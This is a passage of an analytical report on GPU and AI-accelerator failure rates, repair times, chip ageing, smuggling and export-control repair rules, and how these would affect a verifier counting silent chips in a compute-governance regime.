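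Skill has a more straightforward effect on repair time. In the process that Pattabiraman and colleagues model, a failed server goes to a technician only if automatic testing and repair don't fix it. Their example values are 30 minutes for the automatic stage and 3 days for the manual one, which they stress are illustrative, not measurements of a real cluster. If automation fixed 80 percent of failures, the average repair would take about 15 hours. If an operator instead sent every failed server to a technician, the average would be 72 hours, and the operator would have nearly five times as many silent servers with the same hardware and the same low failure rate.

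Repairs also go wrong without anyone noticing. An operator can mark a server as fixed and return it to work while the fault persists, or remove a healthy server after misidentifying the faulty one. A novice operator would probably make both mistakes more often, so it could have more repeat failures and more silent servers than an expert starting with the same equipment.

### A smaller operator with expert partners

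The 504-chip B200 cluster in Korea is closer in size to what a small company or a ministry might run. Its operators also had problem servers, but instead of switching off a suspect server, as the operator in the invented example did, they often gave it small jobs of its own so that the scheduler wouldn't assign it to the 60-server training run. Lablup found that three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. Server gpu074 ran single-server jobs the whole time it was out of the main run. A verifier would probably have received attestations from it throughout, but Meta's failure statistics for large jobs would have left it out.

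Fault detection was patchy even with NVIDIA as a partner. The operators collected 751 kinds of measurement from the cluster, but error codes identified the server and the time in only 10 of 21 failures. No single measurement consistently gave early warning. The operators didn't record the speed of each training step, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing one session with another. One chip never produced an error code, but they had to replace it. The one possible sign of trouble was that its hardware had swapped 254 faulty rows of memory for spare ones over about 55 days. NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore corrections of this kind.

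Lablup also compared ways of recovering after a crash. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the training automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted it. Manual recovery sometimes took as long as 53 hours because failures happened at night or on a weekend. The comparison included only 4 automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones, and it measured the downtime of the job, not of the servers. Automatic restarts mostly failed when the underlying problem was in the software or network.

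One delay that a verifier seems more likely to notice began when the operators replaced some hardware and nobody renewed the software licenses for the chips, so the repaired servers couldn't rejoin the pool. Training needed 60 servers, and retries failed for hours. The operators later switched to floating licenses, which aren't tied to one machine. An expired attestation token could cause the same trouble for a verifier, and an operator without a checklist for returning servers to service would be more likely to let it expire.

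### Firmware and driver updates

There is less evidence for installing updates promptly than for the other practices. The driver fault that Meta ended with a patch had caused about 0.9 failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 0.14 on RSC-2, averaged over all 11 months and all job sizes. But Kokolis and colleagues trace the fault to a regression, a bug introduced by a code change, so prompt updating may have brought it in as well as removed it. Mature operators probably differ from others here by trying an update on a few servers before installing it on all of them.

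In their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) identify mixed hardware and hidden states of the underlying system as the real challenges in large fleets. They also call a failure rate of 0.01 percent "a daily guarantee" at 10,000 chips. If they mean a rate per chip per day, that is one failure a day on average, and about 37 percent of days would have none if failures are independent. With eight chips per server, that rate would be 0.8 failures per 1,000 server-days, near the bottom of the published range.

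### Human error in data-center outages

Surveys cover far more operators than the engineering papers do. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 450 data-center operators that Uptime Institute ran in February and March. Of the 220 who answered a question about significant outages in the past three years, 92 percent called human error at least a minor contributor, and about three in ten called it a major one. In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three ways human error had contributed. Of the 199 who answered, 59 percent chose staff failing to follow procedures, 36 percent chose incorrect procedures, and about a quarter chose having too few staff.

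These results make it plausible that training and discipline prevent outages, but a verifier can't use them to estimate how many. The percentages describe how people explain outages, and nobody divided the outages by server-days or compared skilled operators with unskilled ones. Respondents also judged their own organizations, and Donnellan and colleagues warn that answers may vary with role and sample. The researchers treat human error as a contributing factor because it is often hard to separate from other causes. For example, if a generator fails to start after careless maintenance, the operator will usually record a power failure.

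The outages also mostly differ from the failures in the engineering papers, and include losses of power, cooling, networks and software services. One procedural mistake in a power room could silence every chip on a site, while a broken chip silences itself and perhaps seven others. If staff are untrained, a verifier's data might therefore show occasional large gaps, with an ordinary number of silent chips in between.

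### Sites built in a hurry

The Uptime analysis does not yet focus on dedicated AI data centers because most are new and their designs vary. Donnellan and colleagues report that developers built some large sites quickly, using designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, with relatively little protection against outages. More recent evidence suggests that developers are moving toward sturdier designs. Shortages have also led some owners to buy second-hand electrical equipment, or substitutes from suppliers with no record in data centers. The analysts say these purchases are believed to be linked to several failures, but they don't give a count.

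Hiring won't quickly close the gap. In July, Uptime Institute (2026) reported that operators in its annual survey still faced pressure in recruiting and keeping staff. Newcomers presumably have to compete for the same people.

Vivo, which mainly sells phones, may be the closest example in China of a new operator with a measured failure rate. Its cluster started with a failure rate of 2 percent a day. But vivo trained its own models there, so it had a reason to reduce the failures and the engineers to do it. A company that built a data center as an investment and hoped to rent it out might lack both the motivation and the engineers.

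### A novice with few alarms

In another example with invented numbers, two operators have 1,000 servers each. The experienced operator has 4 faults per 1,000 server-days, detects all of them, and takes the affected server out of service for one day each time. It records 4 failures per 1,000 server-days and has about 4 servers out of service at any moment.

The novice has 10 faults per 1,000 server-days. Seven of them slow the server down or corrupt its results, but the chips keep reporting and nobody notices. The other three stop the server, and the novice records only those, so its recorded failure rate is lower than the expert's. It also takes ten days to find and fix each stopped server, so about 29 of its servers are silent at any time. A verifier that used the novice's recorded rate but assumed the expert's repair time would expect 3 silent servers and find nearly ten times as many.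 The novice's poor records and slow repairs would therefore look like cheating.

A novice that instead restarts every dead server within an hour, but never looks for the cause, would show the opposite pattern. Even if the untreated defects triple the crash rate to 9 per 1,000 server-days, fewer than one server in 1,000 is silent at a typical moment. A verifier who looked only at the missing share would consider this fleet the most compliant of the three, although it is the worst maintained.

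The verifier could learn more by keeping a history for each chip, much as Meta did for each server. The lazy novice's defective servers would go silent briefly and often, while the slow novice's would go silent for ten days at a time. Daily checks would miss most of the one-hour outages, so the verifier would need more frequent attestations or a record on each server of when it last restarted. Even a detailed history couldn't show what a chip was doing while it was silent. An operator that repeatedly disconnected the same 20 servers for secret work would leave much the same pattern as one with 20 defective servers, and the verifier would probably have to test some of the servers to tell the two apart.

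## Chip age, wear and hardware generation

Some operators run much older chips than others. A rich cloud company can install the newest generation every year, while an operator under export controls may have to keep old chips running or turn to a new domestic design that few people have run at scale. If age or design strongly affects failures, a verifier would need to know both for every chip on its register.

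### The hazard rate and the bathtub curve

The hazard rate is the failure rate at a given age among units that have survived to that age. Suppose an operator installed 1,000 chips, 900 still work after four years, and 45 of those fail during the next year. The hazard rate at age four is 45 in 900, or 5 percent a year. Dividing by the original 1,000 would give 4.5 percent, which is too low because that total includes 100 chips that had already failed.

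Engineers often plot hazard against age as a "bathtub curve", which starts high because of early defects, drops to a flat middle, and climbs again as parts wear out. The early drop can happen because defective chips fail first, even if no chip becomes more reliable. If 50 chips in 1,000 have a defect that gives them an average life of six months, and the rest have a yearly hazard of 2 percent, the group's hazard starts at about 12 percent a year. A year later, most of the defective chips have failed, and the group's hazard has fallen to about 3.4 percent.

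In the wear-out phase, each chip really does become more likely to fail. A common way to model this is the Weibull hazard:

h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

Here t is the unit's age, s sets the time scale (about 63 percent of units have failed by age s), and k sets the shape. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. A single Weibull curve can therefore produce only one part of the bathtub curve.

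With the invented values k = 2 and s = 8 years, which don't describe any real chip, the yearly hazard is (2/8)(1/8), or about 3 percent, at age one and (2/8)(5/8), or about 16 percent, at age five. A server with eight such chips would have about 0.7 chip failures per 1,000 server-days at age one and 3.4 at age five. If each failure silenced the whole server for ten days, about 0.7 percent of servers would be silent at any time in a one-year-old fleet and 3.3 percent in a five-year-old fleet. A verifier that took its baseline from the younger fleet would find nearly five times as many silent servers in the older fleet as it expected.

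Wear should matter most for failures that end in hardware replacement. Many of the failures that operators publish end with a reset or a software patch, and there is no obvious reason for a driver bug to become more common as a chip ages.

### The Titan supercomputer

The fullest public record of how thousands of chips age comes from Titan, once the world's fastest supercomputer, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 servers, each with one NVIDIA K20X, a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip from which NVIDIA's AI chips descend). It mostly ran scientific simulations.

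Titan had one failure every seven days in its early years, fewer than the projected one every 24 hours, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018). GPU failures began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors, which a chip's memory can detect but not correct, ended 58 jobs in all of 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. Heavy losses in April 2016 made the scale of the problem clear. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day.

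Titan's later failure rate was about 80 times its early rate, although the comparison is rough because the early figure counts failed jobs and the later one counts lost servers. The later rate was 0.64 failures per 1,000 server-days with one chip per server, equivalent to about 5 for a hypothetical server with eight chips. A rate of 5 is unremarkable compared with Meta's, but Meta's totals include faults that didn't damage any hardware, while Titan's cards themselves were failing.

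By late 2016, investigators had traced the failures to a manufacturing problem on the card that carried the GPU, not in the GPU itself. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's short summary of the later research, identifies the problem as silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor. The summary dates the failures from 2016, when they surged, although they first rose in 2015.

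Technicians couldn't easily repair the resistor, so Oak Ridge had to replace whole cards. NVIDIA no longer made the K20X, and its failure models hadn't predicted the need for so many replacements. Oak Ridge had replaced roughly 8,500 cards by early 2017. After more cards were found or specially made, the total reached 9,500 by July, about half of the machine's cards.

NVIDIA used a model to choose which cards to replace, based on each card's age, past failures, position and exposure to heat. At the peak, the model predicted over 90 percent of the failures. Zimmer and colleagues report that heat was the main contributor to the failures, and that cards at the top of a rack failed sooner and more often than those lower down.

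Even with NVIDIA's help, Oak Ridge could replace only half of the cards. An operator with no replacements that lost 12 servers a day would lose about 4,400 in a year, or 23 percent of a machine this size. To a verifier, those losses would look as if someone were steadily removing chips from the building.

### What survival analysis found on Titan

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation with methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. These methods can handle "censored" units, those still working when observation stopped. Such a card has no known failure date, but it lasted at least that long, so the researchers counted it among the cards at risk until observation of it ended.

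One of the methods was the Cox proportional hazards model, which assumes that a unit's circumstances multiply a shared hazard curve:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)

The curve h₀(t) describes how the baseline hazard changes with age, and x describes a factor such as a card's position in its cabinet. If exp(βx) is 2 for the top position, a card there has twice the baseline hazard at every age.

Ostrouchov and colleagues found that the reliability of Titan's cards varied with cooling and job scheduling. Cards farther from the cool air had a higher risk of failure, as did cards in the parts of the machine where the scheduler filled gaps with extra jobs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory attributes the scheduling effect to heavier use. Two cards installed on the same day could therefore wear at different speeds, so a card's age would be only a rough guide to its condition.

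Ostrouchov and colleagues also concluded that cards installed before 1 January 2016, the old batch, failed through different mechanisms from those installed later. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed data on the 19,319 old-batch cards in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. Of these cards, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server, 22 percent in total. The lost connections clustered around a card age of 3.5 years. Double-bit errors peaked twice, once near the same age, so Min, Hong and colleagues suggested that these errors had two separate causes.

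Age alone probably didn't cause the peak in failures at 3.5 years, although it resembles ordinary wear-out. A defective resistor made the K20X cards vulnerable, corrosion took years to damage them, and heat seems to have influenced which cards failed first. With a sounder resistor, a K20X might have passed 3.5 years without trouble. Tests on new cards would have missed the problem, because the cards worked well for more than two years.

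Only a few new-batch cards failed, which is consistent with a defect specific to the old batch. But Titan closed in the summer of 2019, when even a card installed at the start of 2016 was only about 3.5 years old, so the new cards never got much older than the age at which the old ones had failed in large numbers.

Zimmer and colleagues' comparison of the two groups also doesn't show how much of the difference came from age, because the older cards came from a different batch as well. For a simplified calculation made after the replacements, they assumed that one server a day would fail among those with the 9,500 newer cards and five a day among those with the 9,188 older cards, about a fivefold difference per card. At those rates, a job on 4,000 servers would run for 57 hours between failures on newer cards and 11 hours on older ones.

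The replacements also make failure rates harder to estimate for the oldest cards. Survival analysis can account for cards that were removed early, but only if they weren't removed because they were likely to fail. Oak Ridge removed the cards that NVIDIA thought most likely to fail. The old cards that stayed were presumably more reliable than average, so a hazard estimated from them may be too low.

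Statisticians still use these data. In *SSH-Net*, Min, Wang and Chen (2026) trained a neural network on them to predict when and how a card will fail, and they cite two studies of GPU lifetimes from 2025. New work on GPU lifetimes relies on a product that NVIDIA had stopped making by 2017, probably because no operator of modern AI chips has released the lifetimes of tens of thousands of them.

### Age and generation are different things

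An "old chip" can be an old unit or an old design. An A100 installed this year is a newer unit than an H100 from the first shipments, though it belongs to an older generation. Engineers are also still finding a design's bugs during its first year in the field, and a new unit of the same model installed three years later benefits from their fixes.

Published failure rates show no clear trend across NVIDIA generations. Meta's A100 clusters had 2.3 and 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, training jobs on Hopper chips had 1.3 to 3.8, and the Korean-run Blackwell cluster had 2.9 to 6.1. A fairer comparison requires data on two generations from one operator, using the same definitions for both.

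### A100 and H100 chips at the University of Illinois

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for Delta, a University of Illinois system that serves researchers across the United States. Delta has 448 A100s and 608 H100s in two clusters. Each H100 shares a module, the GH200, with a CPU, so the results may not carry over fully to H100s sold separately.

| | A100 | H100 |
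|---|---|---|
| Period observed | 895 days | 146 days |
| Average utilization | 51% | 41% |
| Mean temperature | 40°C | 37°C |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| The same, per 100 chips per year | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Errors in the GPU system processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors in links between chips (NVLink) | 1,922 | 0 |
| Average time to return a failed server to service | 0.88 hours | 2.2 hours |
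| Estimated availability of a server | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |

An H100's memory had uncorrectable errors 3.2 times as often as an A100's. Most of this difference probably comes from memory size, because each H100 has 96 gigabytes and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only 24 percent shorter on the H100. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that lower signaling voltage and taller, hotter memory stacks explain the rest.

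The counts are also small. If the errors occurred at random, 34 and 24 events would be compatible with a true ratio between about 1.9 and 5.4. Errors also repeated on the same machine, as in the Korean-run cluster. Both H100 memory incidents that the paper describes in detail happened on one server, gh083, within six days.

Other hardware improved from the A100 to the H100. The GPU system processor, a small processor on the chip that takes over work from the driver, produced thousands of errors on the A100s and three on the H100s. Many of the A100 errors were presumably repeats of the same fault, since only 31 jobs encountered one. Cui and colleagues credit the GH200's tighter packaging and better drivers for the improvement. It is hard to attribute to the hardware generation alone, because the A100 record starts in 2022, two years before the H100 record, and includes years of older software.

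An average A100 server had a critical error every 154 hours, and an average H100 server had one every 292 hours. The H100 servers had about half the error rate but took 2.5 times as long to return to service, so the two types were out of service for similar shares of the time, an estimated 0.6 percent for the A100 servers and 0.7 percent for the H100 servers.

Both shares are probably too high. Cui and colleagues assumed that every critical error takes a server down, but most of the errors involved the memory management unit, and a bug in a user's program can cause such errors. They also report 5,700 server-hours of GPU downtime. If this total covers both clusters, it is only about 0.2 percent of the hours in the study.

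Cui and colleagues describe failure rates by age as a bathtub curve, but their data cover only part of one. Before Delta opened to users, its staff tested it heavily, replaced hardware and fixed software, and critical errors came about every 9 minutes across the system. Once it was in operation, they came every 1.4 hours, and the hazard varied without any clear trend. The A100s had been in operation for about two and a half years when the study ended, which may be too early for wear-out. Their hazard estimates were also very noisy, with a standard deviation 11 times the mean, so a gradual rise could easily have gone unnoticed.

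The H100s were new and observed for less than five months, so some of their memory errors may come from early defects and become rarer. Light use is a weaker objection to comparing them with the A100s, because their utilization was only 10 percentage points lower.

Replacements are the best measure of permanent failure. Four A100s were replaced in 895 days, or about 0.4 percent a year, and two H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8 percent a year. With so few replacements, the true rates could easily be the same.

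### New designs in their first months

A new chip design can fail often even when every chip is new. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes training software for "early-life" accelerators, the company's term for AI chips whose design and software have not yet matured. In the first phase of deployment, a cluster of more than 1,600 of them averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. With eight accelerators per server, that is up to 28 disruptions per 1,000 server-days, more than four times the rate on Meta's RSC-1.

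Many training jobs failed within their first 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun. Microsoft's engineers took this as a sign that some servers already had hardware problems when the jobs started. Mature platforms have standard error codes, but a notable share of the disruptions on this platform fitted no defined type, and some servers hung without explanation. Alarms designed for mature platforms often missed the new faults.

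Repairs were also slow at first, taking 116 hours to return a faulty server to use. That fell to 12 hours after Microsoft introduced automatic testing and repair. If each disruption took one server out for that long and the disruption rate stayed at 28, the share of servers out of service would have fallen from about 12 percent to 1.3 percent. The later figure is plausible, because Microsoft reports that 94.45 percent of the cluster's capacity was in effective use and another 3.37 percent was in reserve, which leaves 2.2 percent for everything else, including broken servers.

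So a baseline for a new design might be badly out of date within months. An honest operator's share of missing chips could have fallen from a level that looks like large-scale diversion to one that looks normal, with the same chips in the same building.

### Domestic accelerators in states cut off from NVIDIA

This matters most for states that can't freely buy NVIDIA chips and rely on their own designs instead. The most important of these designs is Huawei's Ascend series in China. No public source appears to give a failure rate with a clear denominator for a large Ascend fleet.

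Huawei presumably has the best failure records for its hardware, but it has a commercial reason to publish only the flattering ones. The failure figures in its ReviveMoE paper don't show how often Huawei's hardware fails, because they evidently come from IBM and Meta. Huawei's engineers may have used those figures because they were already public, so it would be unfair to infer that Huawei's own figures are worse.

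Papers by users would be more convincing, especially if a company ran Ascend and NVIDIA chips side by side and published both failure rates. The available Chinese papers don't do this. ByteDance's incident counts and DeepSeek's error breakdown both come from NVIDIA chips, so they are evidence about how Chinese companies run American hardware. Even a good user paper would warrant some caution, since a company that depends on Huawei for chips might hesitate to publish results that embarrass Huawei.

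Press reports can reveal problems that neither makers nor users want to publish. But a report that a training run on domestic chips failed would be weak evidence about the missing share, because immature software could have caused the failure, and the report would rarely include how many servers were used or how many days they ran. A verifier could use such a report as a reason to ask for logs, but not as a substitute for them.

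The early months of Microsoft's cluster suggest that a new platform will have frequent faults, poor error codes and slow diagnosis, then improve rapidly if the operator works at it. It is therefore reasonable to guess that domestic accelerators fail more often than NVIDIA's at first, but this evidence doesn't show how many times more often. A design that has been in production for several years may no longer have these early problems.

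A state under export controls could therefore have two unusual fleets, one of aging NVIDIA chips and one of domestic chips whose design is still new. Industry claims about how long chips last in China are about the NVIDIA chips, so they aren't evidence about the domestic ones.

### Do older AI chips fail more often?

The claim that chips fail more as they age is still mostly inferred for current AI chips. Titan's older cards clearly failed more, but they had a defective resistor, and the GPU itself was sound. Delta's A100s showed no visible upward trend in failures over two and a half years. Newer generations have had even less time to wear out.

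There are decent physical reasons to expect chips to wear out eventually. Repeated heating and cooling can loosen the contact between a chip and its board. An A100 or H100 can also replace only 512 faulty rows of memory with spares, after which it can't repair further faults this way. One would expect older chips to reach that limit first. On Delta, however, the new H100s had eight failed row replacements within five months, while the older A100s had none in 895 days.

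The evidence for high early failure rates is stronger. Delta and Microsoft's cluster both had many more problems at the start than later, although much of the improvement came from engineers' fixes rather than from weak chips failing early. During the first two or three years, a verifier would have more reason to make allowances for new installations than for old ones.

The case for an allowance at five or six years depends on data that operators have not made public. The oldest A100s are now more than six years old, and cloud companies must know how many they have replaced. Useful records would list each chip's installation date, production batch, position and hours of use, and whether it failed or the operator retired it while it still worked. The production batch may be as important as the age. If chips from one batch stopped responding at several unrelated operators at about the same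 time, a shared defect like Titan's would be a more likely explanation than simultaneous cheating, but a verifier that recorded only ages would miss the connection.

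## Gray-market chips, repairs and spare parts under export controls

An operator can normally ask the maker to replace a failed chip, but that may be impossible if the operator bought the chip on the gray market, meaning outside the maker's authorized channels. Smugglers, resellers and refurbishers supply this market, and their chips usually come without a warranty or support.

Gray-market buying could raise an operator's missing share in two ways. The chips might break more often, which would raise the failure rate, r, or they might stay broken for longer, which would raise the repair time, R. The evidence for longer repairs is considerably better than the evidence for more frequent failures.

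### How many chips this could concern

Most of the public evidence is about China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

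A newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100 in this estimate. A verifier counts chips, so the number of physical chips is more relevant. Epoch AI estimates this number at about 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. At eight chips per server, 466,000 would fill about 58,000 servers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the about 157,000 chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated sales of each. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses. Epoch AI thinks that authorities and journalists detect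 between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling, and the total varies widely across that range.

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its sales model from Grunewald and Fist.

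NVIDIA has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. A verifier responsible for China would still have to decide what failure rate to expect from hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

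Smuggling also makes the register inaccurate before any chip breaks. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a rack of Blackwell chips in loan documents from Shanghai, where the owner had offered the rack as collateral. A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reported that Gigabyte then said it had shipped a server found in Shanghai to Malaysia. If a verifier had registered such a machine in Malaysia, its chips would be missing there while still working in China.

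### Do gray-market chips fail more often?

Gray-market chips may fail more often, for several reasons. A reseller may offer a used chip as new, so the buyer gets a part that has already spent some of its life. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) includes two such problems among the possible reasons for a device to fail before its intended lifespan: a recycled chip that a system designer used unknowingly, and a defective chip that a factory or a dishonest employee shipped without authorization. Transistors switch slightly more slowly after long use, so a laboratory can sometimes detect prior use by testing a chip's speed, but someone who buys servers through a broker may not have a laboratory.

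Sellers may also know which machines are bad. An operator that searches for lemons (servers that keep failing), as Meta did, has a reason to sell the ones it finds. In the invented fleet from the section on operating skill, 2 percent of the servers were defective. If 10 percent of a resold batch had the same defect, the batch would have about 10 failures per 1,000 server-days, nearly four times that fleet's rate, even though the servers are the same model.

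Chips could also be damaged in transport. Grunewald and Fist report that smugglers have labeled shipments of chips as tea or toys, and a carrier who believes the label may handle the crate less carefully. The largest Blackwell racks weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and several parties can handle them before installation. After installation, a buyer without support may struggle to get firmware updates or advice on cooling. Poor cooling would probably cause more failures, since heat contributed strongly to failures on Titan, but many buyers with a warranty also cool their chips badly.

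A counterfeit made by printing a false model name on an old chip may work for years. But its attestation comes from a key inside the chip, so from the first day it would either report its true identity or fail to produce a valid report. Either way, it would not look to a verifier like a chip that broke down after months of normal reports.

Gray-market chips may also not be much worse than other chips. The largest diversions on Epoch AI's list concern new hardware. Two alleged cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips, and most of those were recent Blackwell models. A server that reaches Shanghai through a shell company has traveled a longer route than usual but hasn't necessarily been used before. Even a used chip can be a good buy, because it has probably survived the period of early failures at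 the start of the bathtub curve.

These mechanisms make a higher failure rate plausible, but they aren't enough to estimate whether it would be 10 percent higher or ten times as high. A convincing test would compare authorized and gray-market chips of the same model in the same building, under the same workload. An operator with both kinds could easily run this test, but to publish the results it would have to admit that it had bought smuggled hardware.

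### The Shenzhen repair firms

The closest thing to field evidence comes from companies that repair these chips. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported that around a dozen small companies in China repaired advanced NVIDIA chips. That count came from two of the companies, both in Shenzhen, which said they mostly repaired H100s, along with A100s and other models. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but the sources asked Reuters not to name them because they feared attention from American or Chinese authorities.

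One of the firms had repaired gaming chips for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. The company had a room with space for 256 servers, where it could test repaired chips in conditions like those in a customer's data center. The other firm had switched from renting out chips to repairing them. It said it could repair up to 200 a month, and it charged about 10 percent of a chip's original price. The work included testing software, repairing fans, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

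Industry sources told Reuters that failure rates had risen because some of the chips had run around the clock for years. They said an NVIDIA chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance.

Treating the sources' two-to-five-year range as a failure rate would be a mistake. If every chip needed a repair once in two to five years, an eight-chip server would need about 4.4 to 11 repairs per 1,000 server-days. Meta's RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, but many needed only a reset. On Delta, the University of Illinois system, less than 1 percent of the chips needed replacement in a year, while the sources' range would mean repairing 20 to 50 percent a year.

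More likely, the sources were describing the ages of the chips that customers brought in. A repair firm doesn't see the healthy chips that stay in use. At the time, the H100 had been on the market for little more than two years and the A100 for about five, so two to five years is also close to the range of possible ages for heavily used chips.

The firms' repair capacity is no better as a measure of failure rates. Together the two could repair up to 8,400 chips a year. If half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 had arrived by the middle of that year, China would have had about 300,000 smuggled chips, and the two firms could have repaired nearly 3 percent of them annually. If all dozen firms had the same average capacity as these two, they could have repaired about 16 percent. But these are maximum capacities, the two firms may be unusually large, and the calculation omits chips that Chinese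 companies bought legally before the ban.

China's repair trade is much better evidence of a lack of manufacturer support than of fragile chips. Elsewhere, according to the sources, NVIDIA usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years, so their failures create no work for small repair firms. Without that support, chips in China would produce a visible repair market even if they were just as reliable.

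NVIDIA told Reuters that only the company and its authorized partners could provide the service and support customers need, and that using restricted products without that support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." NVIDIA is well placed to know how hard its hardware is to maintain, but it also has a strong incentive to discourage smuggling. Customers pay the Shenzhen firms to repair H100s, so they evidently think the repairs are worth the cost.

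Later reporting covers prices more than repairs, and no newer count of the repair firms seems to be public. In April 2026, Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen found that the price of a server with eight B300 chips had nearly doubled in China, to about 7 million yuan ($1 million), as a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply. NVIDIA said it gives diverted systems no service or support, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. By autumn, a B300 "rack" that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere had reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, though the prices suggest that this too was a single server (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). At such prices, an operator in China would repair a machine that an American company might scrap, and might keep it out of service for months while looking for a part.

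### What American rules allow

American export rules treat a broken chip very differently depending on how it reached its owner. Exporters normally need a license to send advanced AI chips to China, but a standing permission called License Exception RPL covers some replacements and repairs. The text is in eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, part of the online edition of American federal regulations. As it stood in August 2026, an exporter could send a replacement part without a new license only if:

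- the original equipment was a lawful export
- the machine needs the part for an immediate repair
- the part replaces another one for one and doesn't improve the machine's performance
- someone destroys the old part or promptly returns it to the supplier

The exception for replacement parts covers only equipment that was lawfully exported, so it excludes smuggled chips. The company sending the part must have exported the original equipment itself or confirmed that the export was authorized. NVIDIA therefore couldn't use the exception to replace a smuggled H100.

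The RPL exception remains available for lawfully exported AI chips in China. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* rules out most exceptions for advanced chips going to China and other restricted destinations, but RPL is one of the few that still apply. No exception applies if a party to the deal is on the Unverified List, which names companies that American officials have not been able to check. The government can also suspend or revoke an exception without notice, so even an honest operator's repairs could suddenly take longer.

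The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips that now reach China legally. Since January 2026, it has let officials review exports of the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The seller must meet conditions on American supply, security and independent testing. Chinese authorities have also reportedly approved H200 imports, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*.

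The January rule has no clause on repairs or spare parts, so the general exception appears to cover licensed H200s unless an individual license requires separate approval for replacements. A Chinese company with licensed H200s might get a defective one replaced almost as quickly as a company in Singapore, while one with smuggled H100s would have to find a repair firm.

Even the licensed operator would have trouble building up a stock of spares. RPL doesn't let exporters send parts abroad for future use. If the original authorization included some spares, the exporter can replace them as the operator uses them, but it can't enlarge the stock. An operator that asked for too few spares at the start would probably need a new license to get more.

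The exception also becomes less useful as machines age. It covers replacements for worn parts, but a separate provision for replacing whole machines excludes equipment worn out through normal use. A replacement can't improve on the original, so once NVIDIA stops making a chip, a newer and faster one may not qualify. Titan's owners had trouble finding replacements for a discontinued product even without export controls.

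It is unclear whether Chinese companies can get NVIDIA to repair A100s they bought before the 2022 ban. BNN Bloomberg reports that NVIDIA cannot legally provide repairs or replacements for restricted products in China. But these chips were exported lawfully, and the text of RPL, last amended in April 2024, seems to allow parts for them. Other export rules, such as those on military users, may block many of these repairs, or NVIDIA may refuse them all to avoid investigating every owner. Until someone establishes what happens when these chips fail, a verifier can't assume that legally bought chips get normal support.

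### Russia and Iran

Operators in sanctioned states have fewer legal options. Exporters can use a US license exception for Iran or Russia only if that country's sanctions rules list it. RPL, the exception for servicing and replacement parts, also forbids exporters to return repaired equipment to countries that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism, including Iran.

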